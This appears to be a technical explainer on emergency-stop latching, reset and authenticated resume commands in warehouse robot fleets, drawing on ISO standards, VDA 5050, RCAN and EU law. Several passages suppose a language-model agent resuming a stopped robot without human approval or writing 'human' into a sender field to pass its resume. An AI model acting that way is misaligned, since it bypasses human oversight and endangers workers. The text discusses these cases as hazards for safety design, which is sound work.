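# Emergency-stop and resume commands in robot fleets: latching, authentication and human approval

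## What stopping, resetting and resuming a robot mean

An emergency stop halts a machine when a person acts to avert harm. It overrides whatever else the machine is doing and holds until someone deliberately resets it. A lathe or press with one operator standing beside it needs little more than a red button. Mobile robots are harder to handle because they carry goods across floors where people walk and take orders from a server over a wireless network, and a language model may help decide those orders. Commands to stop and to start again can then come from several places, including some where the robot is out of sight.

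The example used from here on is a warehouse with 40 mobile robots. Software called a fleet server assigns work to the robots and sends them commands, and a language-model agent decides which jobs the server should hand out. A worker sees robot 17 rolling towards a colleague kneeling at a shelf, and presses the stop button on the robot.

### One press, layer by layer

The emergency stop button is part of a stop circuit. The robot in Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 Shelf Carrier User Guide* (2021) has two of these buttons, and pressing either one breaks the circuit. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MIR 250 Technical Manual* (2020) gives the wiring for buttons on an attachment mounted on top of the same vehicle. A 24-volt signal runs from the safety controller through every button and back to two input pins, and the robot can operate only while both pins receive 24 volts. Pressing a button drops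 them to zero. The circuit is built this way so that a severed cable does the same. Engineers call this design fail-safe because a fault leads to the safe state. In a fail-open design, a fault lets the action go ahead, as when a robot drives on because the message telling it to halt never arrived.

The pins connect to the safety PLC, a programmable logic controller that monitors the safety functions and is separate from the robot's main computer. It acts on the motors through contactors, which are heavy switches that open when their coil loses current. Two of them are wired in series, so if one sticks, the other still cuts the power. Another pair rewires the motors so that their own coils absorb the energy of the remaining rotation and slow the wheels. The mechanical brakes need 48 volts to stay off and clamp when they lose that voltage. Mobile Industrial Robots' newer *MiR250 User Guide*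 (2023) still lists the safety PLC and both types of contactor.

To move the MiR250, the robot computer plans a path and turns it into wheel speeds, and a motor controller turns those speeds into current. Neither is involved in the emergency stop. When someone presses the button, robot 17's computer may well be calculating a route around the kneeling colleague, and it can continue, but no current reaches the wheels.

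The robot reports the stop to the fleet server by radio. The German automotive association VDA and the machinery association VDMA publish a widely applicable interface for this link, VDA 5050. Under its current version, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), each robot sends a status message with an emergency-stop field. The field is set to "manual" if someone must acknowledge the stop at the robot, "remote" for a facility-wide stop that someone acknowledges from elsewhere, or "none". Robot 17 sends "manual". The server can now route the other 39 robots around it, and the agent, one layer above the server, learns from its next status query that a robot is unavailable and a job is late.

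So pressing the stop button acts at the bottom of the stack, and the top only receives a report of it. Commands to move travel from the top down. The next order for robot 17 will come from the agent and the server, which had no part in the stop.

### Emergency stop, protective stop, pause

If the worker had done nothing, a laser scanner on robot 17 might have detected the colleague and halted the robot automatically. This is called a protective stop. A safety device starts it, and it may end automatically under defined conditions. Under VDA 5050, for example, if something enters the safety field while a robot is picking up a load, the pick action pauses and continues once the field is clear. Some protective stops need human attention. On the MiR250, a fault in the motor control system triggers a protective stop, and somebody has to resolve the fault before the robot can leave the stop.

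A pause is an ordinary operational halt with no safety guarantee. When an operator pauses a mission through the MiR250's interface, the robot enters "operational stop", which the safety PLC does not monitor as it does protective and emergency stops. In VDA 5050, the fleet server pauses a robot with the command startPause and ends the pause with stopPause, and every compliant robot must support both.

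A button's colour and position don't show which of these a press will trigger. VDA allows for robots with a hardware button that triggers startPause, and on a robot configured that way, a stopPause message can set the machine moving again. If robot 17 had such a button, the worker would have pressed it believing the robot would stay put, but the server could restart it from across the building.

### Three ways of coming to rest

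IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

In a category 0 stop, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, every joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path and loses power once it stands still. Universal Robots uses category 1 for its emergency stop. Its "safeguard stop", which a light curtain or scanner typically triggers, is category 2. The arm holds a monitored standstill with its drives powered, and can resume automatically or after a manual reset, depending on how the installer sets it up.

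If a stopped robot keeps its power, control equipment must keep holding it still. Cutting the power removes that dependence but may drop a load or upset the robot's balance, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning-based robotics. A walking biped would fall, so the humanoid work cell in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) commands a standing halt instead. Robot 17 has wheels and runs on a flat floor, so cutting its power is reasonable.

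### Latch, reset, resume

A stop signal may last only a fraction of a second, so a latch keeps the robot stopped after the signal ends. The latch is often partly mechanical. The button stays in, and under ABB's *Safety manual for robot* the stop holds until a person intentionally disengages the device that triggered it. The rest of the latch is logic, which ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* sets out as a function block, a ready-made piece of program for a safety controller.

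The block's main output is either enabled (the machine may run) or disabled. When someone presses the button, the output is disabled, and it stays disabled after the button comes back out. To enable it again, the reset signal must change from false to true. The block treats a permanently true reset signal as an error and keeps the output disabled, so nobody can defeat the latch by wedging the reset button down. The block also has a true-or-false input for automatic reset. When that input is true, the stop is not latched, because the block no longer waits for the reset signal after a press.

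Reset is the deliberate act that clears a latch. It permits motion but does not start it. Resume is the separate command that starts motion again, and release, as used here, means the whole process of reset followed by resume. The software of Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, has this distinction. A program clears the stop by setting its level to "none", and Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* warns developers that this allows the motors to power on but does not turn them on. CRTK, an open programming interface for robots, is stricter about order. Its resume command works from the paused state, in which the motors still have power, and is invalid after a fault has cut the power.

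In a warehouse, a resume can closely follow a reset. The mechanical brakes of a MiR250 release automatically when the robot receives a new order that requires it to move. Suppose the worker helps the colleague up, pulls the button out and resets robot 17. If an order is waiting on the server, the robot may drive off seconds later, resumed by a server that has no view of the aisle rather than by the worker.

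### How reliable is reliable enough

A safety-rated function is one that its makers have built and assessed to a stated reliability. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* describes two scales for this, the Performance Level (PL) from the standard ISO 13849-1 and the Safety Integrity Level (SIL) from IEC 62061, along with a numerical measure, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. PL runs from a to e and SIL for machinery from 1 to 3, with e and 3 the most reliable.

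Doosan Robotics' *safety rated stop function* puts the probability of a dangerous failure per hour in the company's robot arms at 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ for the emergency stop (PL e, SIL 3) and 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ for the protective stop (PL d, SIL 2). That is one dangerous failure in about 35 million hours, or some 4,000 years, of continuous running for the emergency stop, and one in roughly 640 years for the protective stop. A fleet of 40 robots running around the clock with stop functions of this quality would average one dangerous failure about every century for the emergency stop and every 16 years for the protective stop. A failure would injure someone only if it coincided with a need to stop.

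A pause command sent by a fleet server has no such figure. VDA states that its interface sets no functional safety requirements and should not be used as a safety standard.

### A message is not a switch

A stop sent as a software message depends on a sender, a network, a receiver and a program that acts on it, while a stop that cuts power only has to disconnect the supply. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a robot with both. Its wireless software stop makes the arms and head hold their position and cuts power to the wheeled base, so that people can push the robot aside. Its hardware stop cuts battery power to every motor, every sensor and the control computer. Nothing on the robot can then override the stop, but the robot also can't report its condition.

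Software can make up for some of its weakness with a heartbeat, which is a regular signal, and a watchdog, a timer that stops the robot when the signal fails to arrive. Spot's stop service works like this. One or more programs outside the robot must check in at set intervals. Each time, the robot sends a number and the program must return it with every bit inverted. The correct reply shows that a program is running but not who is answering, since anyone can invert bits. A wrong answer does not restart the timer. If the time runs out, the robot turns off its motor power, according to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*.

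The protection a watchdog gives depends on its settings. Boston Dynamics allows timeouts of up to 65,530 seconds, a little over 18 hours, for the check-in that Spot's firmware verifies. Since software version 3.3, developers can also operate the robot without the check-in service.

Under VDA 5050, a robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives on to the last point on its route that the server has cleared, whereas a robot that relies on a heartbeat stops when the signal is lost. Driving on is sensible for throughput, since a patch of weak radio coverage would otherwise strand robots all over the warehouse. But commands go out on a "best effort" basis, the messaging protocol's lowest delivery setting, so a pause sent to robot 17 during a dropout may never reach it, and the robot keeps moving towards the last cleared point.

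| Stop | If the network fails | If the main computer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Button on the MiR250, through the safety PLC | Works | Works |
| Laser scanner on the MiR250, through the safety PLC | Works | Works |
| Spot's heartbeat and watchdog | Motor power goes off after the timeout | Depends on the part of the check that runs in firmware |
| Pause message under VDA 5050 | May be lost; the robot drives to its last cleared point | No program is left to carry it out |

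Gao and colleagues conclude that when a robot depends on remote computing, emergency responses on the robot itself must still work if the connection is lost. Remote stops are still useful because nobody can reach 40 robots at once, but they supplement the emergency-stop button.

### What an agent adds

A language model produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it call tools. The model writes the name of a function and its arguments, and the program executes the call. Gao and colleagues note that language models can already select among the skills a robot can execute. In the warehouse, the tools might be "assign job", "pause robot" and "resume robot", each of which results in a command from the fleet server. The agent doesn't need direct access to the motors, because the server sends the robots any command it accepts from the agent.

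An agent's program can also halt before executing a call and wait for a person's decision, which is called a human-in-the-loop interrupt. KnowNo, a planning method that the survey describes, interrupts when it is uncertain which action to take. A language model scores several candidate actions, and a statistical procedure calibrated on earlier tasks discards the weak ones so that the remaining set includes a correct action with a chosen probability. The robot acts if one candidate remains and asks a person for help if several do. The coverage guarantee holds across tasks drawn from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, and it does not certify physical safety.

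An interrupt that asks for human approval has to fire on every resume after an emergency stop, however confident the model is. If it fired only when the model was uncertain, an agent with a late job and a stationary robot could easily settle on "resume robot 17" as the only option and go ahead without asking anyone, while a colleague was still on the floor.

### Three questions

Nearly anyone should be able to stop a robot, since a needless stop loses only some minutes of work. A needless release can kill someone, so releasing a robot requires proof of who sent the command and which stop it applies to. If robot 17 stops, is reset and stops again, a delayed resume command meant for the first stop must not end the second. A stop counter, a number that increases with each stop, prevents this by letting a resume command specify which stop it applies to.

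Software can receive a stop message and still fail to act on it. The safety handler, the code that carries out stop, reset and resume messages, runs only if the program calls it. Many programs have a permissive mode, useful in testing, that skips checks or only logs their results. They also contain early returns, lines that end a function before its later lines run. If an early return in permissive mode comes before the call to the safety handler, the handler doesn't run and the stop message has no effect.

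A click on "approve" does not prove that anyone looked to see whether the aisle was clear. The supervisor who reads "Resume robot 17?" on a screen may be forty metres from the aisle, with a queue of similar requests and only the agent's summary to go on.

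## What safety standards and robot manuals require of latching and release

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides its machinery safety standards into three types. Type A covers basic concepts, type B covers one safety feature across many machines, and type C covers one kind of machine and takes precedence over the other two where they differ. The type-B standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). ISO opened a periodic review of it in October 2025, but the 2015 edition is still current.

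Robot 17 also falls under a type-C standard, ISO's *Industrial trucks*, or ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless trucks. The final draft of the 2023 edition gives "autonomous mobile robot" as another name for such a truck. The draft also counts the control system as part of a driverless truck system, whether it is on the truck or separate from it, so the standard probably covers the warehouse's fleet server too. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), or ISO 10218-1, covers industrial robots and would matter only if robot 17 carried an arm. Even then, it excludes the hazards of mobility when a robot is mounted on a driverless truck or a mobile platform.

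### Stop, hold, reset

ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override all non-protective functions in every operating mode. It must not interfere with other protective functions, such as those that free a trapped person or put out a fire. Once activated, the stop must hold until someone resets it by hand, and no start command may affect the stopped operations before then. The reset itself must not start the machine. The 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1, which ABB quotes in its manual, has the same rule: resetting the command may "only permit restarting".

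"Every operating mode" includes maintenance and test modes, so a software setting that skips the stop handler breaks the rule. The ban on start commands also matters for fleets, because the server may keep sending orders to a stopped robot. If the robot stores an order and executes it as soon as a worker resets the button, the reset has in effect started the machine. The robot has to discard such orders or hold them until it receives a separate resume command.

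The latch is partly mechanical because ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the previous edition of the standard, introduced a requirement that buttons lock mechanically when pressed. It also introduced the requirement for a manual reset. A locked button preserves the stop command even if the battery goes flat or the software crashes.

Two less familiar clauses apply to fleets. The first requires the designer to make sure that pressing the button creates no new hazard, so that a person deciding whether to press it doesn't have to weigh the consequences. The second gives each button a "span of control", the part of the machinery that it stops. By default this is the whole machine, but it can be a section or a group of machines if people can tell which without guessing. For example, a button on one robot can stop only that robot, while a button on the wall can stop all 40 robots in a fleet.

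For robot arms, ISO 10218-1 now has separate clauses for the emergency stop, the protective stop and the normal stop, another for restart interlock and reset, and an annex on how to implement them. IBF Solutions says the normal stop is there partly to keep people from using the emergency stop for everyday halts. This matters because emergency stop buttons are not made for frequent use and a worn one may fail in an emergency, according to *Types of stop*, from the Mobile Industrial Robots MiR250 manual.

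For trucks, ISO 3691-4 covers avoiding automatic restart, the emergency stop and detecting people in the path. According to a summary by ANSI, the American standards institute, the brakes must act when the power supply fails and must stop the truck within the range at which it detects people. The 2023 edition also sets maximum distances between emergency stop devices, according to Pilz, a German maker of safety equipment.

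Rules like these guide design and inspection, but showing that a particular robot stops takes validation, which the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, moved into its main part. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, lists what the designer must specify beforehand for each safety function, including the event that triggers it, the response, the time allowed, the required reliability and the conditions for restarting. DGUV also notes that the software chapter has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. A warehouse can buy a robot with a validated stop and connect it to an AI agent that nobody has assessed.

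### Why the reset acts when the finger lifts

A reset button's signal is high while the button is pressed and low otherwise. A controller can respond to the high level, to the rising edge when the button is pressed, or to the falling edge when it is released. Responding to the level is the worst choice because taping the button down would defeat the latch.

Older editions of ISO 13849-1 called for the reset to occur on the falling edge of the signal. *5.2.2 Manual reset function*, a post on a forum for control engineers, quotes the clause, under which the controller may accept a reset only "by disengaging the actuator from its energized (on) position". This guards against faults that look like a button press. If robot 17 is waiting for a reset and a damaged cable touches the 24-volt supply, the reset signal goes high and stays there. A controller that responds to the rising edge treats this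 as a press and clears the latch with nobody near the button. One that responds to the falling edge does not reset, because the signal never drops.

A loose cable can also make contact and break it again, so designers add time limits. SICK's *sBot Stop* (2019), the manual of a safety system for robot arms, requires the reset signal to be high for between 50 milliseconds and 5 seconds before its falling edge. A shorter pulse may be electrical noise, and a longer one may be a jammed button. PLCnext's *Additional signal sequence diagrams* describes a function block with adjustable minimum and maximum times, and CODESYS gives 2 seconds as a typical maximum.

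Many industrial controllers nevertheless use the rising edge, as ABB's and Schneider Electric's blocks do. Schneider Electric's *Reset input* acknowledges that this departs from ISO 13849-1 and suggests extra measures against an unintended start. Rockwell Automation's *Emergency Stop (ESTOP)* describes a partial remedy. When the emergency button is released, the block checks whether the reset signal is already high, and if so, it displays a warning and stays off. This check catches a reset button that has been taped down, but not a cable that fails later.

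DGUV reads the 2023 edition as accepting either edge, as long as the controller monitors the signal for a change. The falling edge is therefore no longer compulsory, though it still covers a fault that the rising edge misses.

A reset message sent over a network lacks the signal edge that a physical button produces when someone presses or releases it. If the server includes "reset: true" in every message, the effect on the robot is the same as taping down its reset button. The nearest equivalent of an edge is a message that identifies one stop by its number and works only once.

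### Two stops in one manual

MiR says four situations cause a protective stop on the MiR250. In three of them (turning the mode key, finishing start-up, and a fault in the safety or motor control system), the robot stays stopped until someone fixes any fault and presses a flashing Restart button. The fourth is an object in the laser scanner's protective field, and the robot resumes by itself two seconds after the object has gone.

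An emergency stop on the same robot ends only after someone releases the button and then presses Restart. Until then, nobody can move the robot or send it on a mission.

The difference is sensible because the scanner that starts a protective stop keeps monitoring its field and can detect when it is clear. In two seconds, a person at normal walking pace covers nearly three metres. An emergency stop button signals only that a person saw a danger, which the scanner may never have detected, such as a hand under the shelf beside robot 17 or a load about to slide. Either danger could remain while the scanner field is empty, so a person has to judge whether it has passed.

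Manuals for robot arms also treat emergency stops and protective stops differently. SICK requires a manual reset and restart after an emergency stop but allows either an automatic or a manual one after a protective stop. If the restart is automatic, SICK asks for at least two emergency stop buttons, one inside the monitored area within easy reach of the robot and one outside it. Doosan Robotics lets a worker resume an arm after a protective stop by pushing it lightly, if the installer has enabled this and the tool is inside a zone set up for collaboration.

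Risks vary across the places where a truck travels, so whether it may restart automatically depends partly on where it is. An annex to ISO 3691-4 classifies zones of the floor, and an extract from the earlier edition in a TÜV Rheinland white paper (2021) includes a column for whether automatic restart is permitted. Other columns cover the clearance between truck and wall, working detection of people, and maximum speed.

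### Who may reset, and from where

According to Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, a plant's control centre may not reset an emergency stop for individual machines that each have their own controller. Pilz reads ISO 13850 as allowing a reset only at the device where the stop began, by intentional human action and after the hazard has gone. A summary of the 2006 edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery*, also restricts the reset to the place where someone initiated the stop.

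Fleet software pulls the other way. The "remote" value in VDA 5050's emergency-stop field suggests that its designers expected a central clear to exist.

The argument for resetting at the robot is that someone standing beside robot 17 can see the colleague on the floor, and the person who pressed the button knows why. A supervisor at a screen may not know about the colleague or the reason for the stop. Clause 5.2.2, *Manual reset function*, requires the reset button to be outside the danger zone, with a good view for checking that nobody is inside. The 2023 edition adds a rule on remote access. DGUV explains that, by default, the designer must limit such access so that no danger can arise from people being in the hazard zone unnoticed.

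The case for a central clear begins with the time it takes to reset robots one by one. If a supervisor stops the whole fleet over a false fire alarm and each robot takes three minutes to reach and reset, one worker needs two hours to free all 40. By the thirtieth robot, that worker is pressing Restart without looking. A supervisor who knows that a fleet-wide stop takes two hours to clear will also hesitate to press the button, although under ISO 13850 that decision should not depend on such calculations. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 also requires designers to minimise any motive for defeating safety functions, and having to walk to 40 robots is a strong motive.

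The two positions conflict less than they first appear to, because Pilz requires the reset to be made at the device that started the stop. If the supervisor stopped all 40 robots with a button on the wall, clearing that stop for all of them at the wall follows the rule. The rule forbids a central reset that also clears the button on robot 17.

Nobody at the wall can see every aisle. Pilz allows additional reset devices where the view from the emergency stop button is incomplete, subject to the risk assessment. The ISO 13849-1 clause calls for a special procedure in that case, such as having one person press a first button inside the danger zone and then a second button outside it within a limited time. In the warehouse, a worker could walk each aisle and press a button at its far end, and the central reset would work only if every aisle's button had been pressed in the last few minutes.

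A remote reset is defensible if it clears only a stop that began remotely and if someone has checked the floor since the stop, on foot or through cameras with no blind spots. The robots' own safeguards must be working, because the clause allows a reset only when all safety functions are operative. The robots must then stay still until they receive a separate resume command. The clause also requires the parts that provide the reset to be reliable enough not to weaken the stop they clear. An ordinary message from an ordinary server does not meet that requirement, even if a signature proves who sent it. IDEC notes that ISO 10218-2, the companion standard for complete robot installations, gained a clause on local control, remote control and single point of control in 2025, so the question is no longer confined to warehouses.

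None of these conditions would let the agent reset a stop on any robot, because ISO 13850 requires an intentional human action and a language model's function call isn't one. The agent can report that robot 17 is stopped and ask someone to inspect it.

### A set of causes instead of one flag

ABB's function block is a latch for a single button. A robot in a fleet needs several latches, because several people can stop it for unrelated reasons. If every stop sets the same flag, anyone who clears their own stop also clears everyone else's.

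A safer design gives each robot a set of open stop causes. Each entry names a source and a stop number, such as "button on robot 17, stop 412". The rules are short:

- A stop adds its cause to the set and halts the robot. Adding the same cause twice changes nothing.
- A reset names one cause and removes that cause only, provided that it comes from the place entitled to clear it.
- A resume works only if the set is empty when the resume arrives. Otherwise the robot discards it.

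These rules give the robot three states. It is *held* while the set contains anything, *ready* when the set is empty but the robot has not received a resume command, and *moving* after it receives one. It cannot go directly from held to moving.

Suppose the worker presses the button on robot 17, and the supervisor, hearing a shout and unsure what has happened, stops the whole fleet.

| Event | Open causes on robot 17 | Robot 17 | The other 39 |
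|---|---|---|---|
| Worker presses the button on robot 17 | Button | Held | Moving |
| Supervisor stops the fleet | Button, fleet-wide stop | Held | Held |
| Supervisor resets the fleet-wide stop | Button | Held | Ready |
| Server sends a resume to all 40 | Button | Held, discards the resume | Moving |
| Worker releases the button and presses Restart | None | Ready | Moving |
| Server sends robot 17 a new resume | None | Moving | Moving |

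If the software had used a single stop flag, the supervisor's reset would have cleared its only record of the worker's stop. The hardware would still have held robot 17 while the button was in. But if the worker had pulled the button out to free a jammed sleeve and had not yet pressed Restart, only the software would have kept the robot stopped. If the fleet-wide reset could replace Restart, robot 17 would then have been ready to move with two people beside it.

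Discarding the early resume command matters just as much. If robot 17 had stored it, the robot would have started moving as soon as the worker pressed Restart, which is meant only to reset the stop.

Counting open stops instead of listing them is dangerous on a network, because a reset message can arrive twice. A server that gets no confirmation will often send its message again. If the count rises by one for each stop and falls by one for each reset, a duplicate of the supervisor's single reset could take it from two to zero, and robot 17 would be ready even though its own button had not been reset. With a set, the duplicate would have no effect, because the first copy would already have removed that stop.

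Protective stops fit this scheme, but their automatic resume needs an extra rule. The scanner adds a cause when it detects someone, then removes it and issues a resume two seconds after the field clears. Suppose the scanner has already stopped robot 17 when the worker presses the emergency-stop button, and the worker then resets the button while the colleague is still in the scanner's field. Two seconds after the colleague leaves, the robot drives away, although nobody has given a resume since the emergency stop. To prevent this, adding an emergency stop to the set of causes must immediately cancel the scanner's automatic resume, so that only a deliberate resume can restart the robot.

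The stop causes can be stored on different computers. On a robot like the MiR250, the safety PLC holds the causes from the button and the scanner, and ordinary software would hold the fleet-wide one unless the warehouse installs a safety-rated radio link. The robot may move only if neither the PLC nor the software holds a cause. Ordinary software can add a cause, but it must never be able to remove one from the PLC.

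### Robots that missed the message

Robot 23 is behind a steel rack and out of radio contact when the supervisor sends the fleet a stop command. It never receives the command, so it records no stop and keeps driving. Rules about resets don't help here because they apply only after a robot has registered a stop.

The remedy is to treat lost contact as a stop cause. When the server's heartbeat fails, a watchdog on robot 23 adds "contact lost" to its set of stop causes and halts the robot. When contact returns, the server sends a list of all open stops, and robot 23 adds any it lacks before removing "contact lost". If the fleet-wide stop is still open, robot 23 waits for the supervisor, as the other robots do. A warehouse that lets disconnected robots keep driving, as VDA 5050 does, should not describe its fleet-wide stop as an emergency stop for all 40 robots.

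A robot can also receive the stop and miss the reset. It then stays where it is until the supervisor sends the reset again, which is inconvenient but harmless. The robot should remove a stop only when it receives a message that names that stop. If it dropped any cause missing from the server's list, a server that crashed and came back with an empty memory would send an empty list, and all 40 robots would treat the crash as a reset.

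Switching a robot off and on again raises the same problem, because a set of open stops held in ordinary memory is lost when the power goes off. The MiR250 partly solves this by finishing start-up in a protective stop and waiting for someone to press Restart. ABB's block likewise has an input that determines whether it needs a reset after start-up. A robot would also need to fetch the list of open stops before leaving the protective stop. Otherwise, anyone could release it from a fleet-wide stop by switching it off and on and pressing Restart.

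### A padlock is not a latch

If a technician has to reach under robot 17 to remove a strap wound around one of its wheels, pressing the emergency stop button first is not enough, because anyone passing can pull it out again. ISO 13850 notes that the emergency stop does not count as a measure to prevent unexpected start-up.

The established protection for this work is lockout/tagout. The technician disconnects the battery, fixes a personal padlock and a name tag to the disconnect switch, and keeps the key. Energy can remain in the machine, so the technician also lowers or props up a raised lifting platform, then tries to start the robot to confirm that it has no power. Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule on hazardous energy, 29 CFR 1910.147, push buttons and other control-circuit devices do not count as energy-isolating devices. A software latch is even further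 from qualifying, because it is only data stored in a controller.

When several people work on the same machine, each adds a padlock, and the switch stays open until the last one is removed. A set of stop causes works the same way, keeping the robot stopped until every cause is cleared, but it is easier to override. An administrator with the right password can empty the set from another building. Removing an absent technician's padlock takes a bolt cutter, and the American rule requires the employer to verify that the technician has left the site and to try to contact them.

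A fleet server should still record the lockout. It can enter "maintenance" as a cause so that it assigns robot 17 no work and routes the other robots around it. This entry helps with planning, but the technician still needs the padlock to protect their hand from injury.

### What European law adds

The Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, still governs new machines in the European Union. Pilz quotes the Directive's rule that it must be possible to start a machine only through "voluntary actuation of a control device provided for the purpose". The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Directive from 20 January 2027 and applies directly in every member state. It keeps this rule and the rule that releasing an emergency stop device may permit a restart but not cause one.

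Both laws also make an exception, which fleets rely on, for machines in automatic mode. These may restart after a stoppage without anyone's intervention, provided that this creates no hazardous situation. A server can therefore send robot 17 its resume command after a human reset, as long as the operator can show that the restart is safe. Neither law requires a person to approve that command as well when an agent is choosing the jobs, but requiring approval is still sounder after an emergency stop, because the server has no information about the aisle.

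The Regulation also covers remote supervision of autonomous mobile machinery, which the Directive did not mention. A supervisor may remotely stop or start such a machine, or move it to a safe position. The system must allow these actions only while the supervisor can see, directly or indirectly, the area where the machine moves and works, and while the protective devices are operational. A camera can provide an indirect view, but a status line on a screen or an agent's report that the aisle is clear does not. This requirement is the strongest legal support for the conditions on remote reset, and it rules out the most convenient version, in which one supervisor clears stops at several warehouses from a list.

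Following a standard can give a manufacturer a presumption of conformity with the law, but only after the EU has cited that standard in its *Official Journal*. The European edition of ISO 10218-1 maps its clauses to the Directive and lists the hazards of mobile machinery as not covered. Before relying on a standard, manufacturers will have to check that the Commission has cited it under the Regulation.

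Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. An agent that assigns jobs to robots is more likely to count as high-risk if it acts as a safety component, or if it also assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour.

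Article 14 is much less detailed than ISO 13850. It requires a way to stop the AI system, but does not cover latching, reset or who may start the system again. In the warehouse, the AI system is the agent. If the supervisor halts the agent, the fleet server can still dispatch the jobs it already has, and robot 17 can keep driving towards the colleague at the shelf.

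## How fleet protocols authenticate stop and resume messages

Anyone who can reach a robot's stop button can stop the robot without a password. When a command arrives by radio, the robot's software must accept or reject it based only on the message, often without certainty about who sent it.

Software that can't fully verify a message should still obey a stop but ignore a resume, because an unnecessary stop delays work by minutes, while resuming when it isn't warranted can kill someone.

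When harm would be much worse than delay, a robot should need far less evidence that a message is genuine to obey a stop than to obey a resume. Let p be the probability that the message is genuine, D the loss from a needless delay, and H the expected loss from the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Obeying a stop is better on average when p × H > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + H). Obeying a resume is better on average when p × D > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (D + H). If H is 10,000 times D, the robot should obey a stop that has more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being genuine, and refuse a resume that has more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false. The factor of 10,000 is only an illustration, but any large factor gives the same pattern.

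### If anyone can halt the fleet

The obvious objection to obeying doubtful stops is that it makes a fleet easy to sabotage. Someone in the car park with a laptop could keep 40 robots standing still all night. The arithmetic doesn't settle this because p, the share of doubtful stops that are genuine, isn't constant. It falls once attackers learn that the robots obey doubtful stops and send more of them. False stops also make the fleet less safe. A worker who has cleared twenty of them will probably clear the next one without looking, and a manager may switch the remote stop off.

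A robot's stop button doesn't depend on the network, so a person beside the robot can still stop it, however strict the rule for authenticating radio messages. The rule matters most for people who see the danger from somewhere else, such as a supervisor watching a camera.

The warehouse can also have its devices sign their stop messages. A digital signature is a value that the sender computes from the message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. If a signed stop has a minor defect, such as a key that expired yesterday or a message ID that the robot has seen before, the robot should stop anyway and log the defect. It makes sense to obey even an unsigned stop from an unknown device on a closed network that only the warehouse's own equipment can reach, because the chance that the stop is real is well above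 1 in 10,000. On a network open to the internet, that chance is probably too low to justify stopping.

Rate limits help with the rest, but a limit that drops genuine stops is dangerous. The robot can obey every properly signed stop and limit only how often a doubtful sender may halt it again after a release. After the third such stop in an hour, for example, it could ignore that sender and alert the supervisor. The robot doesn't need to process copies that arrive while it is already stopped.

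Finally, an attacker could still halt the fleet despite strict checking, because robots that stop when they lose contact will also stop when someone jams their radio signal. Signing stop messages prevents the easy remote attack, but not jamming from somewhere nearby, such as the car park.

### What RCAN requires

RCAN, the Robot Communication and Autonomy Network, is an open-source protocol from a small project whose rules set opposite defaults. Its conformance claims are self-reported. OpenCastor is robot software that implements the protocol. Its *Changelog* (2026) reports a conformance test score of 100 out of 100 for a demonstration robot named Bob and marks its compliance with safety standards as self-declared. RCAN's *Safety Conformance* lists the same robot as a development machine with software-only safety and no safety rating.

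RCAN's documents differ on which version is current. *Protocol History* (2025) lists version 1.2, from November 2025, as the latest, while the RCAN specification now gives 3.2.2 as the stable version. In between, OpenCastor added versions 1.5 and 1.6 on 17 March 2026 and version 2.2 ten days later. The detailed rules on replay, delivery and short stop messages date from 1.5 and 1.6. The contents list of 3.2.2 has chapters on authentication and safety invariants but none named for those three subjects, so a developer should check each rule against 3.2.2 before relying on it.

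RCAN has five safety invariants, rules that no configuration or remote command may override:

- The robot's own safety checks take precedence over any network command.
- Safety messages skip the queue of ordinary commands.
- An emergency stop holds until an operator clears it with an authenticated command, ESTOP_CLEAR.
- The AI model that controls the robot cannot change the stop state or the safety limits.
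- The software records every safety event in a log that reveals tampering.

A compliant robot publishes the status of all five invariants at a fixed web address. In the project's example, a robot reports that all five are true and that it has no physical stop button and no safety rating. A safety rating would describe how often the software fails to follow the invariants, which describe its intended behavior.

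Stops are exempt from several checks. A robot whose clock isn't synchronised normally accepts commands only from its owner's devices on the same network, but it must accept an emergency stop regardless. Stops are also exempt from any minimum identity level, such as a verified email address, that an operator sets for people who control the robot. RCAN version 1.2 forbids rate limits on safety messages, which suits signed stops better than stops whose authenticity is in doubt. It also forbids a broadcast to a group of robots from overriding a local emergency stop, which is consistent with keeping a separate entry for each stop cause.

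The rules for clearing a stop are less consistent. When the AI model stops responding, a watchdog halts the robot. RCAN describes the robot as staying idle until the model reconnects and sends ESTOP_CLEAR, but a few lines later it requires an operator to send that message. The first version would let the model clear a stop, which the fourth invariant forbids. RCAN's *Message Type Reference* lists STOP, ESTOP and RESUME as safety messages but not ESTOP_CLEAR, so it is unclear whether reset and resume are separate commands.

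The same reference gives each message a field for the type of sender, which can be a human, a robot, a cloud function or a system. If the field is missing, the receiver assumes a human. This default is harmless for a stop, but it lets a resume with no stated sender type pass as a human's. The sender also fills in the field itself, so an agent's program could write "human". A robot should identify a resume's sender from the key that signed the message.

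### A real stop that arrives late

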